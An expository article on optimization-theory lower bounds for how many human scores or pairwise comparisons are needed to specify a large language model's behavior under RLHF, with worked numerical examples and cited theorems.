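# How many human judgments it takes to specify the behavior of a large model

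## Human judgments as answers to an optimizer's questions

Companies that build large language models train them partly on human judgments. A person marks the better of two answers that a model gave to the same prompt, or gives a single answer a thumbs up or down. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a prompt into text, so that it produces more answers of the kind people liked. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* has 2.8 trillion weights. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit, the information in a fair coin flip. In *Lecture 8* of a course on this kind of training, Lambert describes the thumbs up or down as "a single bit" and adds that when labelers do grade on a finer scale, almost everyone reduces the grades to a chosen and a rejected answer before training on them.

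The supply of judgments is small too, as far as anyone outside the companies can tell. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) reviewed the public documentation of six model families and found that Meta used about 1.4 million comparisons to train Llama 2, and that the data Anthropic released from its early work on Claude contained about 160,000. The developers of the later models in the survey gave no figures. The largest Llama 2 had 70 billion weights, or about 50,000 for each comparison.

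Whether a few human judgments can specify the behavior of a large model is partly a mathematical question. Optimization theorists have been proving for decades how many queries an algorithm needs to find a good point in a large space, and a labeler's choice is the answer to one such query.

### Where the judgments enter

A model has had most of its training before anyone judges it. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights so that it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model writes fluently and has absorbed a great deal of knowledge, but it continues text and does not reliably do what a user asks.

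Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual remedy. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still present its three steps as the standard pipeline:

1. **Supervised fine-tuning.** People write good answers, and the model learns to imitate them. OpenAI hired 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts.
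2. **Reward modeling.** People rank several of the model's outputs for the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which output they would prefer. OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts here, with four to nine outputs to rank for each.
3. **Policy optimization.** The language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the weights to raise the scores. The 31,000 prompts in this step carried no human labels at all.

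The second step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one, the Bradley-Terry model, gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), where r_A and r_B are their rewards. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of one unit gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every reward does not change the predictions, and comparisons cannot determine the absolute level of a reward.

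Developers train reward models because human judgments are expensive. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that developers want a reward that reflects human preferences while asking humans as seldom as possible. A reward model can score millions of answers, but all those scores derive from the same fixed set of human choices, plus whatever the model inherited from its own pretraining. Developers can get new information about what people want only by asking them again. They do this in production, where the pipeline is rarely a single pass and companies keep updating the preference data and the reward models, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

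Comparisons became widely used because people can often tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that relative judgments come naturally to people but provide less information about their preferences than absolute judgments, which are harder to collect.

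InstructGPT illustrates how little information can accompany a large change in a model's behavior. A ranking of nine outputs yields 36 pairs, but nine outputs have only 362,880 possible orders, so the whole ranking carries at most 18.5 bits (ties aside). Even if every prompt had come with nine outputs, the 33,000 rankings would have carried at most about 610,000 bits. Labelers nonetheless preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-weight model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and had no such training. The rankings were not the only cause, since the model also learned from written demonstrations, each of which carries far more than a bit. Still, feedback worked despite containing far fewer bits than the model has weights, at least on the kinds of prompt that OpenAI's customers were sending.

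### Oracles and query complexity

In the standard setting of optimization theory, an algorithm searches for a point x, described by d numbers, at which some unknown function f takes its best value. It can get information about f only by sending questions to a source of answers, called an oracle. A value oracle returns f(x), exactly or with noise, at any point the algorithm chooses. A comparison oracle returns only which of two points is better.

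RLHF fits this description if we treat x as a setting of the weights, f(x) as a measure of how well people would like the resulting model, and the labeler as the oracle. The fit is loose because a labeler sees only one or two outputs on one prompt, which gives only noisy information about f(x).

Chewi's *Lectures on Optimization* (2026) defines query complexity as the smallest number of queries with which some algorithm can get within a chosen tolerance of the best value for every function in a given class. This measure doesn't count computation between queries, so it is the right one when human answers are scarce, but not for estimating a training run's electricity costs.

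The definition needs the phrase "every function in a given class" because, for any single function, there is an algorithm that makes no queries and prints the correct answer already written into its code. Chewi uses this example to show that it isn't meaningful to talk about the difficulty of one function, and that a theorem has to concern an algorithm that succeeds on every function in a class without being given advance information about which function it is. A lower bound is a proof that no algorithm can do this with fewer than a stated number of queries.

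Such a bound describes the worst case, the hardest function in the class, but the function someone faces in practice may be easy. Theorists can also study the typical case by drawing the function at random from a probability distribution and counting the queries an algorithm needs on average. The two counts can differ enormously, and much of the argument about human feedback depends on which one applies.

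The results are stated in asymptotic notation. O(d) means at most some constant times d, Ω(d) means at least some constant times d, and Θ(d) means both, with constants that do not depend on d. For example, an algorithm that needs 3d + 20 answers needs Θ(d) answers. The notation omits the constant, which can matter a great deal. Both d/100 and 100d are Ω(d), but for a model with a billion weights, d/100 is ten million answers and 100d is a hundred billion.

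### The counting bound

One lower bound requires no assumptions about f. Suppose exactly one of N possible behaviors is right, and an algorithm must find it from yes/no answers. After q answers, the algorithm could have received at most 2^q different sequences of yes and no. It makes one final guess for each sequence, so it has at most 2^q possible guesses. If 2^q is smaller than N, some behavior is never guessed, and the algorithm fails whenever that behavior is the right one. So q must be at least log₂ N, which means at least 20 answers for a million behaviors. The argument allows the algorithm to choose each question based on earlier answers, so doing that cannot lower the bound.

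log₂ N is a minimum, and real questions may need more judgments, because reaching it requires questions that split the remaining candidates about in half. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives geometric conditions under which such questions exist and a number of queries proportional to log N is enough. Asking which of two answers is better is not guaranteed to split the possible behaviors that evenly.

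Noise increases the minimum number of judgments needed. *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2014) contains the general method, which is to put an upper bound on the useful information in each answer, then divide the information the algorithm needs by that bound. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people choose the better of two responses 73% of the time when their rewards differ by one unit. If either response was equally likely to be the better one, a single choice carries about 0.16 bits about which it is, so six such judgments carry roughly one bit.

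A prior, meaning whatever the learner already favors before any judgment arrives, lowers the average number of questions needed but not the worst case. When some behaviors are more probable than others from the start, entropy takes the place of log₂ N. Entropy is the sum of p·log₂(1/p) over all the options, where p is each option's probability, and *Twenty (simple) questions* (2016) gives the standard result that no yes/no strategy can use fewer questions than this on average. With 1,024 equally likely behaviors, the entropy is 10 bits. If one behavior has probability 0.9 and the other 1,023 share the rest equally, the entropy falls to 1.47 bits. Asking about the favorite first, and searching the others only if the answer is no, takes two questions on average, which is close to that limit. In the worst case it takes eleven, one more than when all the behaviors were equally likely.

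Weights vary continuously, so the count needs a version for points in space. Let the target be an unknown point in a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and let the algorithm succeed if its guess lands within a distance e of the target. The volume of a ball of radius r is a constant times r^d, a formula that *Uniform Mean Estimation for Heavy-Tailed Distributions via Median-of-Means* (2025) uses for a similar count. Each guess therefore serves at most a fraction e^d of the big ball. With q answers there are at most 2^q guesses, and together they must serve all of it, so 2^q·e^d has to be at least 1. Taking logarithms gives

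q ≥ d·log₂(1/e).

For d = 1,000 and e = 0.1, this is 1,000 × 3.3219, or about 3,322 answers. A typical target is no easier than the worst one here. If the point is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball, an algorithm that stops ten answers short succeeds at most about one time in a thousand. The count is also close to the number of answers needed. A theorem in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) implies that (1 + 2/e)^d small balls are enough to cover the large one, so 4,393 answers would be enough in this case if the algorithm could ask any yes/no question.

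In this formula, the number of answers depends much more on dimension than on precision. Going from e = 0.1 to e = 0.01 only doubles the count, however large d is. But if d is the 2.8 trillion weights of Kimi-K3.1-Pro, locating a point to within a tenth of the radius already takes 9.3 trillion answers, more than a thousand from every person alive. The 1.4 million comparisons behind Llama 2, at one bit each, could locate a point to that precision in at most about 421,000 dimensions. The next two sections give bounds for the harder cases where the oracle returns only scores or only comparisons.

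### Three meanings of "specify"

Nobody needs to locate a model's weights to within a tenth of anything, so it matters what the judgments are supposed to specify.

Fixing the weights is the most demanding reading of "specify," and it requires some information that is useless because it doesn't affect behavior. In a network layer with 1,000 internal units, reordering the units along with their connections changes the list of weights but not the outputs. Picking out one ordering takes about 8,500 bits, which a labeler who sees only outputs could never supply.

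Specifying behavior can also mean fixing the reward function, the rule that scores answers. This function can have far fewer parameters than the model. In the simplest version that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward is a weighted sum of features that the pretrained model already computes. GPT-3 has 12,288 of these features and 175 billion weights. Even when the reward is known, the model's behavior also depends on where training started and how strongly it optimized the reward.

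Specifying a model's behavior, in the sense closest to what users care about, means fixing what it does on the inputs that matter. Suppose there are 1,000 such inputs, and on each the model should either help or refuse. There are 2^1,000 possible behaviors, so 1,000 yes/no answers are enough, however many weights the model has. If the developer also knows that the right behavior follows one of sixteen simple rules, four well-chosen answers could identify the rule. The remaining difficulties are knowing which inputs matter and getting the model to keep following the rule on inputs that nobody judged.

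A lower bound for one of these targets does not apply to the others. Even if specifying the weights provably takes trillions of answers, a few thousand could still be enough to specify the behavior.

### Measuring the distance from the base model

Behavior has to be measured without counting weights, usually by KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to the same outputs. If the trained model assigns output y the probability P(y) and the base model assigns it Q(y), the KL divergence of P from Q, in bits, is the sum over all outputs of P(y)·log₂(P(y)/Q(y)).

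Suppose that for some prompt the base model gives a clear reply with probability 0.25, a vague one with probability 0.5 and a rude one with probability 0.25. After training, the model gives the clear reply with probability 0.5, the vague one with probability 0.5 and never gives the rude one. The clear reply contributes 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 and the other two contribute nothing, so the divergence is 0.5 bits (or 0.35 nats, the unit for natural logarithms). The divergence in the other direction, from the trained model back to the base model, is infinite, because no finite reweighting can make a reply possible once its probability is zero.

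The third step of RLHF uses this quantity as a penalty. The algorithm maximizes the average reward minus a constant τ times the KL divergence from a reference model, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. If τ is two reward units per bit, the penalty for the change in the example is one unit, so the change is worthwhile only if it raises the average reward by more than one unit. Liu and colleagues explain that the penalty is there because the reward model is imperfect, and a language model that drifts too far from the reference can exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better.

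KL divergence also connects to the counting bound. Moving all the probability onto a reply that the base model gave one time in 1,024 produces a KL divergence of log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, the same number of bits needed to single out one of 1,024 equally likely options. That calculation doesn't depend on the number of weights, and the two main views of the problem differ over how much that number should matter. On one view, human judgments carry too little information to specify the behavior of a model with billions of weights, so something else must determine most of what the model does. On the other, pretraining has already specified most of the behavior, and people's answers only have to pick among behaviors that the base model already makes fairly likely.

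## Lower bounds when each answer is a score

A score can carry far more information than a choice between two outputs, and most theorems about scores allow it unlimited digits. Even so, the number of scores an algorithm needs grows at least in proportion to the dimension d for every class of functions below. This also gives a lower bound for comparisons. Two exact scores are enough to tell which of two points is better, so a problem that needs T exact scores needs at least T/2 comparisons.

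### The grid argument

Suppose an algorithm searches a cube with sides of length 1 for the lowest value of f. It knows only that f is Lipschitz, which means that moving a distance r changes f by at most L·r, for some known constant L. Distance here means the largest change in any one coordinate. Theorists usually minimize, but replacing f with −f makes this a search for the model people like best.

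Dividing each side of the cube into p equal parts gives p^d small cubes. Suppose the oracle answers 0 to every query, and some small cube contains neither a query nor the algorithm's final guess. Then f could be 0 everywhere outside that small cube and dip at its center. The center is 1/(2p) from the nearest face, so the Lipschitz condition allows a dip of depth L/(2p). This function fits every answer, and the final guess misses its minimum by the full depth of the dip. That depth equals e when p = L/(2e), so to get an error below e, an algorithm must place a query or its final guess in every one of the (L/2e)^d small cubes.

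With L = 2, e = 0.01 and ten dimensions, that comes to 100^10, or 10^20 queries. If everyone alive gave one score per second, collecting them would take about 400 years. Asking for the value in the middle of every small cube guarantees an error of at most e, so brute force is essentially the best method. Randomizing the queries hardly helps, because if the dip is equally likely to be in any of the small cubes, an algorithm that checks half of them finds it half the time.

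If the algorithm could ask any yes/no question, 67 answers would locate the right small cube, since log₂ 10^20 is 66.4. It needs far more scores because each one describes only the neighborhood of a single point, so no query is equivalent to asking whether the dip is in the left half of the cube.

### What convexity changes

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph, as with a bowl. A flat graph with a narrow dip is not convex, because a line from the bottom of the dip to a distant point on the flat part would run below the graph.

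Convexity also lets the algorithm use the slope at a point x to discard everything on the uphill side of x, because every point there has a value at least as high as f(x). It can measure the slope with d + 1 scores, one at x and one a tiny step away along each axis. If it always measures the slope at the center of gravity of the remaining region, each cut leaves at most about 63% of that region's volume.

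In the ten-dimensional example, f can vary by at most 2 over the cube, so an error of 0.01 is 0.5% of its range. Points with no more than that error fill at least 0.005^10 of the cube, and 116 cuts shrink the remaining region below that size. At 11 scores per cut, the algorithm needs 1,276 scores instead of 10^20. In general, the number of scores it needs is proportional to d²·log(1/e), where e is now the error as a fraction of the range.

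The calculation assumes that f has no kinks, so that tiny steps reveal its slope. Protasov removed this assumption in 1996 with a deterministic method that works for any continuous convex function and needs at most order d²·log(d + 1)·log(1/e) exact values. For thirty years nobody knew whether the factor of d² was necessary. The best lower bound was of order d, and it came from the easier problem in which the oracle supplies slopes as well as values.

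*Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, July 2026) closed the gap up to logarithmic factors. It proves that, for deterministic algorithms and convex functions on a ball of radius 1 with L = 1, getting within 10⁻⁷/√d of the minimum takes at least order d²/log(d + 1) exact values. This tolerance is demanding, at about a seven-millionth of the depth of the functions used in the proof.

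Kerger credits an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, with solving the problem. In 148 minutes it produced a first proof, which holds for a much finer tolerance of order 1/d³. A second session of 230 minutes led to the proof for 1/√d. The proof-checking language Lean has verified the first proof. Checking the second would require a good deal of convex geometry that Lean's libraries do not yet contain.

Kerger's argument doesn't cover algorithms that make random choices. In the same month, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved the corresponding bound for those in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*. A randomized algorithm that gets within e of the minimum with probability at least 1/2 on every such function needs at least order d·min{d, 1/e²} exact values, again up to a logarithm. When e is smaller than 1/√d, this is the same d²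 as before. When e is larger, it is d/e², which a method Shamir published in 2017 achieves.

An algorithm that receives slopes can succeed with on the order of 1/e² of them, whatever the dimension. At coarse tolerances, an algorithm that receives scores instead needs about d times as many answers. This makes sense because a slope consists of d numbers, while a score is a single number.

### How a resisting oracle works

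In the grid argument, the oracle chooses its function only after the algorithm starts querying it. Theorists call this a resisting oracle. It is a legitimate method of proof against a deterministic algorithm, even though real objectives don't change in response to queries.

Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, use a version that shows clearly where the factor d comes from. Their function contains a series of hidden directions, u₁, u₂ and so on. Each direction affects the value of f only after the algorithm has moved some way along the previous one, and an output is bad if it has made too little progress along any of them. The proof then runs as follows:

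1. The prover leaves u₁ open and answers the first queries as if f had no hidden directions. These answers are correct for any u₁ that is perpendicular to all the points in the queries.
2. After about d/2 queries, the prover picks a u₁ that is perpendicular to all of them. One always exists, because d/2 points can span at most d/2 of the d dimensions. None of the earlier answers has to change.
3. The prover repeats this for u₂, u₃ and the rest, keeping each new direction nearly perpendicular to the queries from earlier stages as well.
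4. When the algorithm stops, the prover makes the current direction perpendicular to the final output too, so the output has made no progress along it.

The result is one fixed function that agrees with every answer. If the algorithm had run on this function from the start, it would have made the same queries, received the same answers and returned the same bad output. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Deterministic Exact-Value Complexity for Smooth Convex Optimization*, stress that a single function must fit all the answers. If the answers fitted a different function in each round, the proof would not apply to any actual function.

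Kerger's proof is similar but uses functions with more unknowns. Each function is the maximum of d/2 linear functions, each with d/2 unknown numbers, so there are d²/4 unknowns in all. For each linear function, the prover keeps a set of possibilities that still fit the answers. A query either trims these sets slightly or reduces the dimension of one of them by one. If the algorithm stops too early, the sets still allow two functions that fit all the answers but have minimum points more than 1/600 apart. The algorithm outputs only one point, so it must be too far from at least one of these minimum points.

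To prove a lower bound for randomized algorithms, the prover has to choose the function before the algorithm makes its random choices. The usual approach is to draw the function from a probability distribution and show that every algorithm does badly on average. Peng and colleagues point out that a program whose random seeds are fixed in advance is a deterministic algorithm, so the prover can choose the function after seeing the seeds. They built functions to defeat one sequence of seeds. The program never reached its target with those seeds, but with new ones it succeeded in 17 to 20 runs out of 20.

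### Why unlimited digits do not help

An exact real number has infinitely many digits, which in principle could encode anything. Suppose the minimum is at coordinates 0.12 and 0.34, and a query returns the first coordinate plus a hundredth of the second. The answer is 0.1234, so a single query reveals both coordinates.

The trick depends on each coordinate having only two digits. If the digits go on forever, those of the second coordinate overlap the later digits of the first, and infinitely many pairs of coordinates give the same sum. An exact answer then amounts to one equation, and it generally takes about d equations to find d unknown numbers. The counting bound needs a limit on the number of bits per answer, so it can't be used in proofs for exact values. Those proofs instead measure how many dimensions, or how much volume, the answers leave undetermined.

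Whether a score could have infinitely many digits rarely matters in practice when people give the scores. A score out of ten carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits. By the counting bound, locating a point in d dimensions to within a tenth of the radius takes d·log₂ 10 bits, and therefore at least d such scores, one per dimension.

### Smooth functions and a worked example

The hardest Lipschitz functions to search have sharp kinks, so smoother functions might take far fewer queries. A function is L-smooth if its slope changes by at most L times the distance moved, so L now limits the curvature rather than the steepness.

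Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues (2026), in *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems*, considered L-smooth convex functions with a minimum somewhere within a distance R of the starting point. The algorithm can use randomness and query any point at all, and it has to come within e of the minimum value with probability at least 2/3. For every e up to LR²/32, the number of exact scores T satisfies

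T ≥ max{ 5d/16, (d/4096)·min{d, √(LR²/e)} }.

The first term comes from the functions f(x) = (L/2)·|x − c|², where c lies somewhere on a sphere of radius R around the starting point, 0. An exact score at x gives the distance from x to c. The algorithm is given the length of c, so it can use this distance to compute the component of c in the direction of x. T scores therefore give at most T components. If c is equally likely to point in any direction, T components account on average for a fraction T/d of R², and the remaining part of c has an average squared length of R²·(1 − T/d).

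An error of at most LR²/32 means the guess is within R/4 of c. If the unknown part of c is longer than R/4, reversing it gives a second possible center that fits all the scores equally well and is more than R/2 away from the first. No guess can be within R/4 of both, so in such cases the algorithm succeeds at most half the time. For the algorithm to succeed two thirds of the time overall, the unknown part must be no longer than R/4 in at least one third of cases. Its squared length is at most R²/16 in that third and at most R² in the rest, so its average is at most 11R²/16. Therefore 1 − T/d is at most 11/16, and T is at least 5d/16.

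For a search over a billion numbers, d = 10⁹, this gives 312.5 million exact scores. A billion scores are enough to find the center of any such bowl exactly, so the bound is within a factor of about three of the number needed for these functions. For the 70 billion weights of the largest Llama 2 model, the formula gives about 21.9 billion exact scores, about 15,600 times the number of comparisons Meta used.

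The second term in the bound comes from bowls that are not round. A quadratic function of d variables has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients, and each exact score gives one equation for them. An algorithm can solve for every coefficient, which takes on the order of d² scores. Or it can repeatedly measure the slope, using 2d scores each time, and move downhill, which takes on the order of √(LR²/e) steps. Dorn and colleagues show that no algorithm can improve on the smaller of these two totals by more than a constant factor. Because the second term is divided by 4096, it exceeds 5d/16 only when √(LR²/e) and d are both above 1,280. With a billion dimensions and e equal to a hundred-millionth of LR², the term is about 2.4 billion scores.

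Wu and colleagues give a method for smooth convex functions with a minimum within R/2 of the start. It uses at most (d + 1)·⌈2√(LR²/e)⌉ scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. At e = LR²/10,000 and a billion dimensions, this upper bound is about 200 billion scores, while the explicit lower bound for the same problem is 312.5 million.

### Functions with many valleys

The objective in training a neural network is not convex. Finding its lowest point is infeasible in the worst case, for much the same reason as in the grid argument, so theorists usually settle for a point where the slope is at most a small number e. Such a point could be a local minimum well above the lowest point, or even a local maximum.

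Even for this easier goal, the number of scores needed grows in proportion to the dimension d. *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (Xia and Yuan, 2026) shows that even a randomized algorithm needs at least order d·HΔ/e² exact scores, where H is the limit on how fast the slope can change and Δ is the height of the starting point above the function's lowest value. This holds when the dimension is large enough for the chosen accuracy e and the function is allowed to be steep enough. An algorithm that receives slopes needs order HΔ/e² of them, so getting only scores again multiplies the number of answers needed by a factor of order d.

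Peng and colleagues give explicit constants for deterministic algorithms. If N = HΔ/e², the number of scores needed is between dN/500 and 10dN, as long as N is at most roughly d/log d. With a billion dimensions and N = 1,000, the range is from two billion to ten trillion.

Xia and Yuan also analyzed an oracle that is closer to a labeler who sees one prompt at a time. Each score comes from one of many sample functions, and the algorithm has to find a nearly level point of their average. It may score the same sample at several points. The number of scores needed rises to order d/e⁴ (leaving out the other constants), so making e ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many scores. The proof rules out learning the useful directions once and reusing them for the rest of the search, because each stage of the hard functions has a new hidden direction that takes more scores to find.

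### When the scores are noisy

Human scores are not exact. Two people often grade the same answer differently, and one person may grade it differently on another day. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, studied an oracle that returns f(x) + w, where w is random noise with mean zero and variance s². They proved that, once T is large enough, no algorithm can guarantee an average error smaller than order

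√(d·s²/T)

after T scores. The bound holds even for strongly convex functions, which curve upward by at least a fixed amount in every direction and are among the easiest to minimize. An algorithm that receives noisy slopes of such a function can get an error of order 1/T. To make the error ten times smaller, it needs ten times as many slopes, but an algorithm with only scores needs a hundred times as many.

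Noisy scores locate a minimum less precisely than noisy slopes because a bowl is nearly flat at the bottom. At a small distance r from the minimum, the value has risen by about r², while the slope has grown to about r. Averaging T answers, each with noise of size s, leaves noise of about s/√T. With scores, the algorithm can't distinguish points whose values differ by less than that, so its error r² stays around s/√T. With slopes, r shrinks to about s/√T, so the error r² shrinks like 1/T.

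The factor d comes from the number of places the minimum could be. Jamieson and colleagues center a bowl on one of at least 2^(d/8) corners of a tiny cube, chosen so that any two differ in at least d/8 coordinates. Telling that many candidates apart takes information proportional to d. If the cube has half-width h, the values of two candidate bowls differ at any point by at most order d·h², so one noisy score gives at most order (d·h²)²/s² of information about which is correct. T scores are too few when T·(d·h²)²/s² is well below d, which means d·h² is well below √(d·s²/T). Picking the wrong corner produces an error of order d·h², which gives the bound.

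Solving for T shows that reaching an error of e takes at least order d·s²/e² scores. With d = 10⁹, s = 1 and e = 0.1, this is 100 billion times a constant that depends on the class of functions. The tiny steps used to measure slopes from exact scores don't help here, because dividing by the step magnifies the noise. If each score has noise of 0.1 and the step is 0.01, the estimated slope is typically off by about 14.

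For some classes of functions, the number of scores needed grows even faster with the dimension d. *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Loginov, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) considers strongly convex functions with extra smoothness, measured by a number β greater than 2, which is roughly how many derivatives change in a controlled way. When the scores are noisy, the number needed is of order d²·e^(−β/(β−1)). Raising β from 3 to 11 lowers the power of 1/e from 1.5 to 1.1 but leaves the d² unchanged. Under a stricter definition of smoothness, the power of d falls to between 3/2 and 5/3, so the number of scores still grows more than proportionally with d.

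### Knowledge that would lower the cost

All these bounds are for the worst case in a class of functions, but the difficulty is not limited to a few unusually hard functions. In the round-bowl example, the center was equally likely to be in any direction, and the algorithm still needed 5d/16 scores to succeed two thirds of the time.

If the algorithm knew that c lay in a particular 1,000-dimensional subspace, 1,000 exact scores would be enough to find c, even with a billion weights. It might also need fewer scores without knowing the subspace. Peng and colleagues, among others, prove bounds in which a smaller effective dimension replaces d.

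A good starting point can also reduce the number of scores needed. In the same example, the starting point has an error of LR²/2. If pretraining has brought the weights close enough to c that LR²/2 is smaller than e, the algorithm can return its starting point without asking for any scores.

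## Lower bounds when each answer is a comparison

Dividing a lower bound for exact scores by two gives a lower bound for comparisons, so with a billion dimensions, the bound of 312.5 million scores becomes a bound of about 156 million comparisons. This bound would hold even if people always chose the better option. People sometimes choose the worse one, most often when the two are nearly equal, and an optimizer has to compare nearly equal options more often as it approaches the best point.

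### How reliability falls as options get closer

Jamieson and colleagues built such mistakes into their comparison oracle. When an algorithm submits two points x and y, the oracle picks the better one with probability at least

1/2 + μ·|f(x) − f(y)|^(κ−1),

up to some maximum reliability. The amount above 1/2 is the oracle's edge over a coin flip. The constant μ sets how sensitive the oracle is, and the exponent κ (kappa), which is at least 1, sets how fast the edge shrinks with the gap between the two values. At κ = 1 the gap drops out of the formula, so the oracle is equally reliable however close the options are. At κ = 2, halving the gap halves the edge, and at κ = 3 it cuts the edge to a quarter.

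The psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice, now a standard one, has κ = 2. In this model, a person's impression of each option is its true value plus random noise, and the person chooses the option with the higher impression. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the difference between two impressions has standard deviation s√2. A person facing a gap of g therefore chooses correctly with probability Φ(g/(s√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For small gaps, this is very close to 1/2 + 0.28·g/s. With s = 1, a gap of 0.2 gives 55.6% correct answers and a gap of 0.1 gives 52.8%. The edge over chance is proportional to the first power of the gap, so κ − 1 = 1.

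The Bradley-Terry model also has κ = 2, because its curve is close to 1/2 + g/4 when the gap g is small. Any smooth curve that passes through 50% with a positive slope has κ = 2 as well. Jamieson and colleagues show that noise with a sharp spike at zero can produce any κ between 1 and 2.

### The lower bound

Their theorem covers smooth, strongly convex functions. After T comparisons, once T is large enough, no algorithm can guarantee an average error smaller than order

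- exp(−cT/d) if κ = 1, where c is a constant, or
- (d/T)^(1/(2(κ−1))) if κ > 1.

Solving for T gives the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of e:

| κ | Comparisons needed, at least of order | Effect of halving the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d·log(1/e) | adds order d comparisons |
| 1.5 | d/e | doubles the number |
| 2 | d/e² | quadruples the number |
| 3 | d/e⁴ | multiplies the number by 16 |

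The row for κ = 2 is the same as Jamieson and colleagues' bound for noisy scores. So when people's scores are noisy, reducing each pair of scores to a single bit changes this lower bound by at most a constant factor.

The constants in the proof are very small. For Thurstone's model with a billion dimensions and s = 1, they imply that getting the average error below 0.004 takes at least 5.4 million comparisons, and getting it below 0.0004 takes at least 540 million.

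### How the proof works

For κ > 1, the proof reuses the candidates from the proof for noisy scores, which are at least 2^(d/8) bowls centered on corners of a tiny cube with half-width h. Any two of these corners are at least h√(d/2) apart, and identifying one takes about d/8 bits.

When the cube is small, each comparison provides very little of that information. Each candidate's values vary by at most order d·h² within the cube, so whichever candidate is the true function, the probability of choosing the better of any two points exceeds 1/2 by at most order μ·(d·h²)^(κ−1). The information in an answer is proportional to the square of this excess. For example, if people choose the better option 51% of the time, one answer carries about 0.0003 bits about which option is better, so it takes about 3,500 answers to get one bit.

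T answers therefore carry information of at most order T·μ²·(d·h²)^(2(κ−1)). If that is less than a small fraction of d, the algorithm ends up closer to the wrong corner with probability more than one in seven, and the resulting error is of order d·h². A larger cube increases this error but also makes the answers more informative, so the strongest bound comes from the largest cube for which T answers are still too few. For that cube, d·h² is of order (d/T)^(1/(2(κ−1))), which is the lower bound on the error.

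At κ = 1, answers are just as reliable for close options as for distant ones, so shrinking the cube does not help prove the lower bound. The proof instead fills a cube of fixed size with a grid of candidates. Halving the grid spacing adds one bit per dimension to the information the algorithm needs, while the information in each answer stays below a fixed limit, so the number of answers needed grows like d·log(1/e). This is the same argument as the counting bound, except that each answer may carry much less than one bit.

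### An algorithm and the remaining gap

Jamieson and colleagues also give an algorithm that improves one randomly chosen coordinate at a time. It keeps an interval that contains the best value of that coordinate, compares the current point with points partway toward the two ends, and uses the answers to shrink the interval. Because the answers are noisy, it repeats each comparison until one option is clearly ahead.

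Settling a comparison could take almost forever if the two points were equally good, for example because they lie on opposite sides of a valley. The algorithm therefore compares the current point with two others in parallel, both on the same side of it, one a third of the way along and the other two thirds. It acts on whichever comparison is settled first. Strong convexity guarantees that at least one of the two is appreciably better or worse than the current point.

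At κ = 1, the algorithm needs order d·log²(1/e) comparisons, ignoring smaller logarithmic factors, which is close to the lower bound. At κ = 2, it needs order d³/e², while the lower bound is d/e². The two depend on e in the same way but differ by a factor of d², which is 10^18 with a billion dimensions.

The algorithm depends on strong convexity. *Dueling Convex Optimization with General Preferences* (Saha, Koren and Mansour, 2022) gives a method that works without it and requires knowing only how the reliability curve behaves near a gap of zero. For smooth convex functions, the number of comparisons grows like 1/e^(4(κ−1)), so at κ = 2, halving the error takes 16 times as many. For strongly convex functions, it grows like 1/e^(2(κ−1)), the same rate as in the lower bound.

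Later lower bounds suggest that d/e² underestimates how fast the number of judgments grows with the dimension d. *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2012) proves that the number of noisy scores has to grow like d². *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi, 2026) proves the same d² growth for noisy comparisons of smooth convex functions that need not be strongly convex. This bound applies in high dimensions and allows comparisons between any two points, while Jamieson and colleagues' proof allows only points inside the small cube.

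The extra factor of d arises because the information in each answer is divided among the d coordinates of the minimum. If T answers provide total Fisher information I, each coordinate has I/d on average, so the squared error is about d/I per coordinate, or d²/I in total.

In one case of their theorem, people choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, the starting point is 128 reward units worse than the best point, and the algorithm has to end up, on average, at most an eighth as far from the best point as it started. With a billion dimensions, this takes at least 16 billion comparisons.

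### Comparisons without noise

If people never made mistakes, comparisons would be almost as useful as exact scores. Richtárik and Mahran proved this in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* (November 2026) for L-smooth convex functions of d variables with a minimum within distance R of the starting point. Their method gets within e of the minimum value using on the order of d·√(LR²/e) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. Dorn and colleagues' lower bound for exact scores implies that no comparison method can do much better when LR²/e is between 32 and d².

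Earlier methods needed more comparisons. Zhang and Li's 2024 methods use order d·LR²/e or order d², up to logarithmic factors. In 2021, Saha, Koren and Mansour had reached order d·LR²/e even when answers are wrong at a constant rate.

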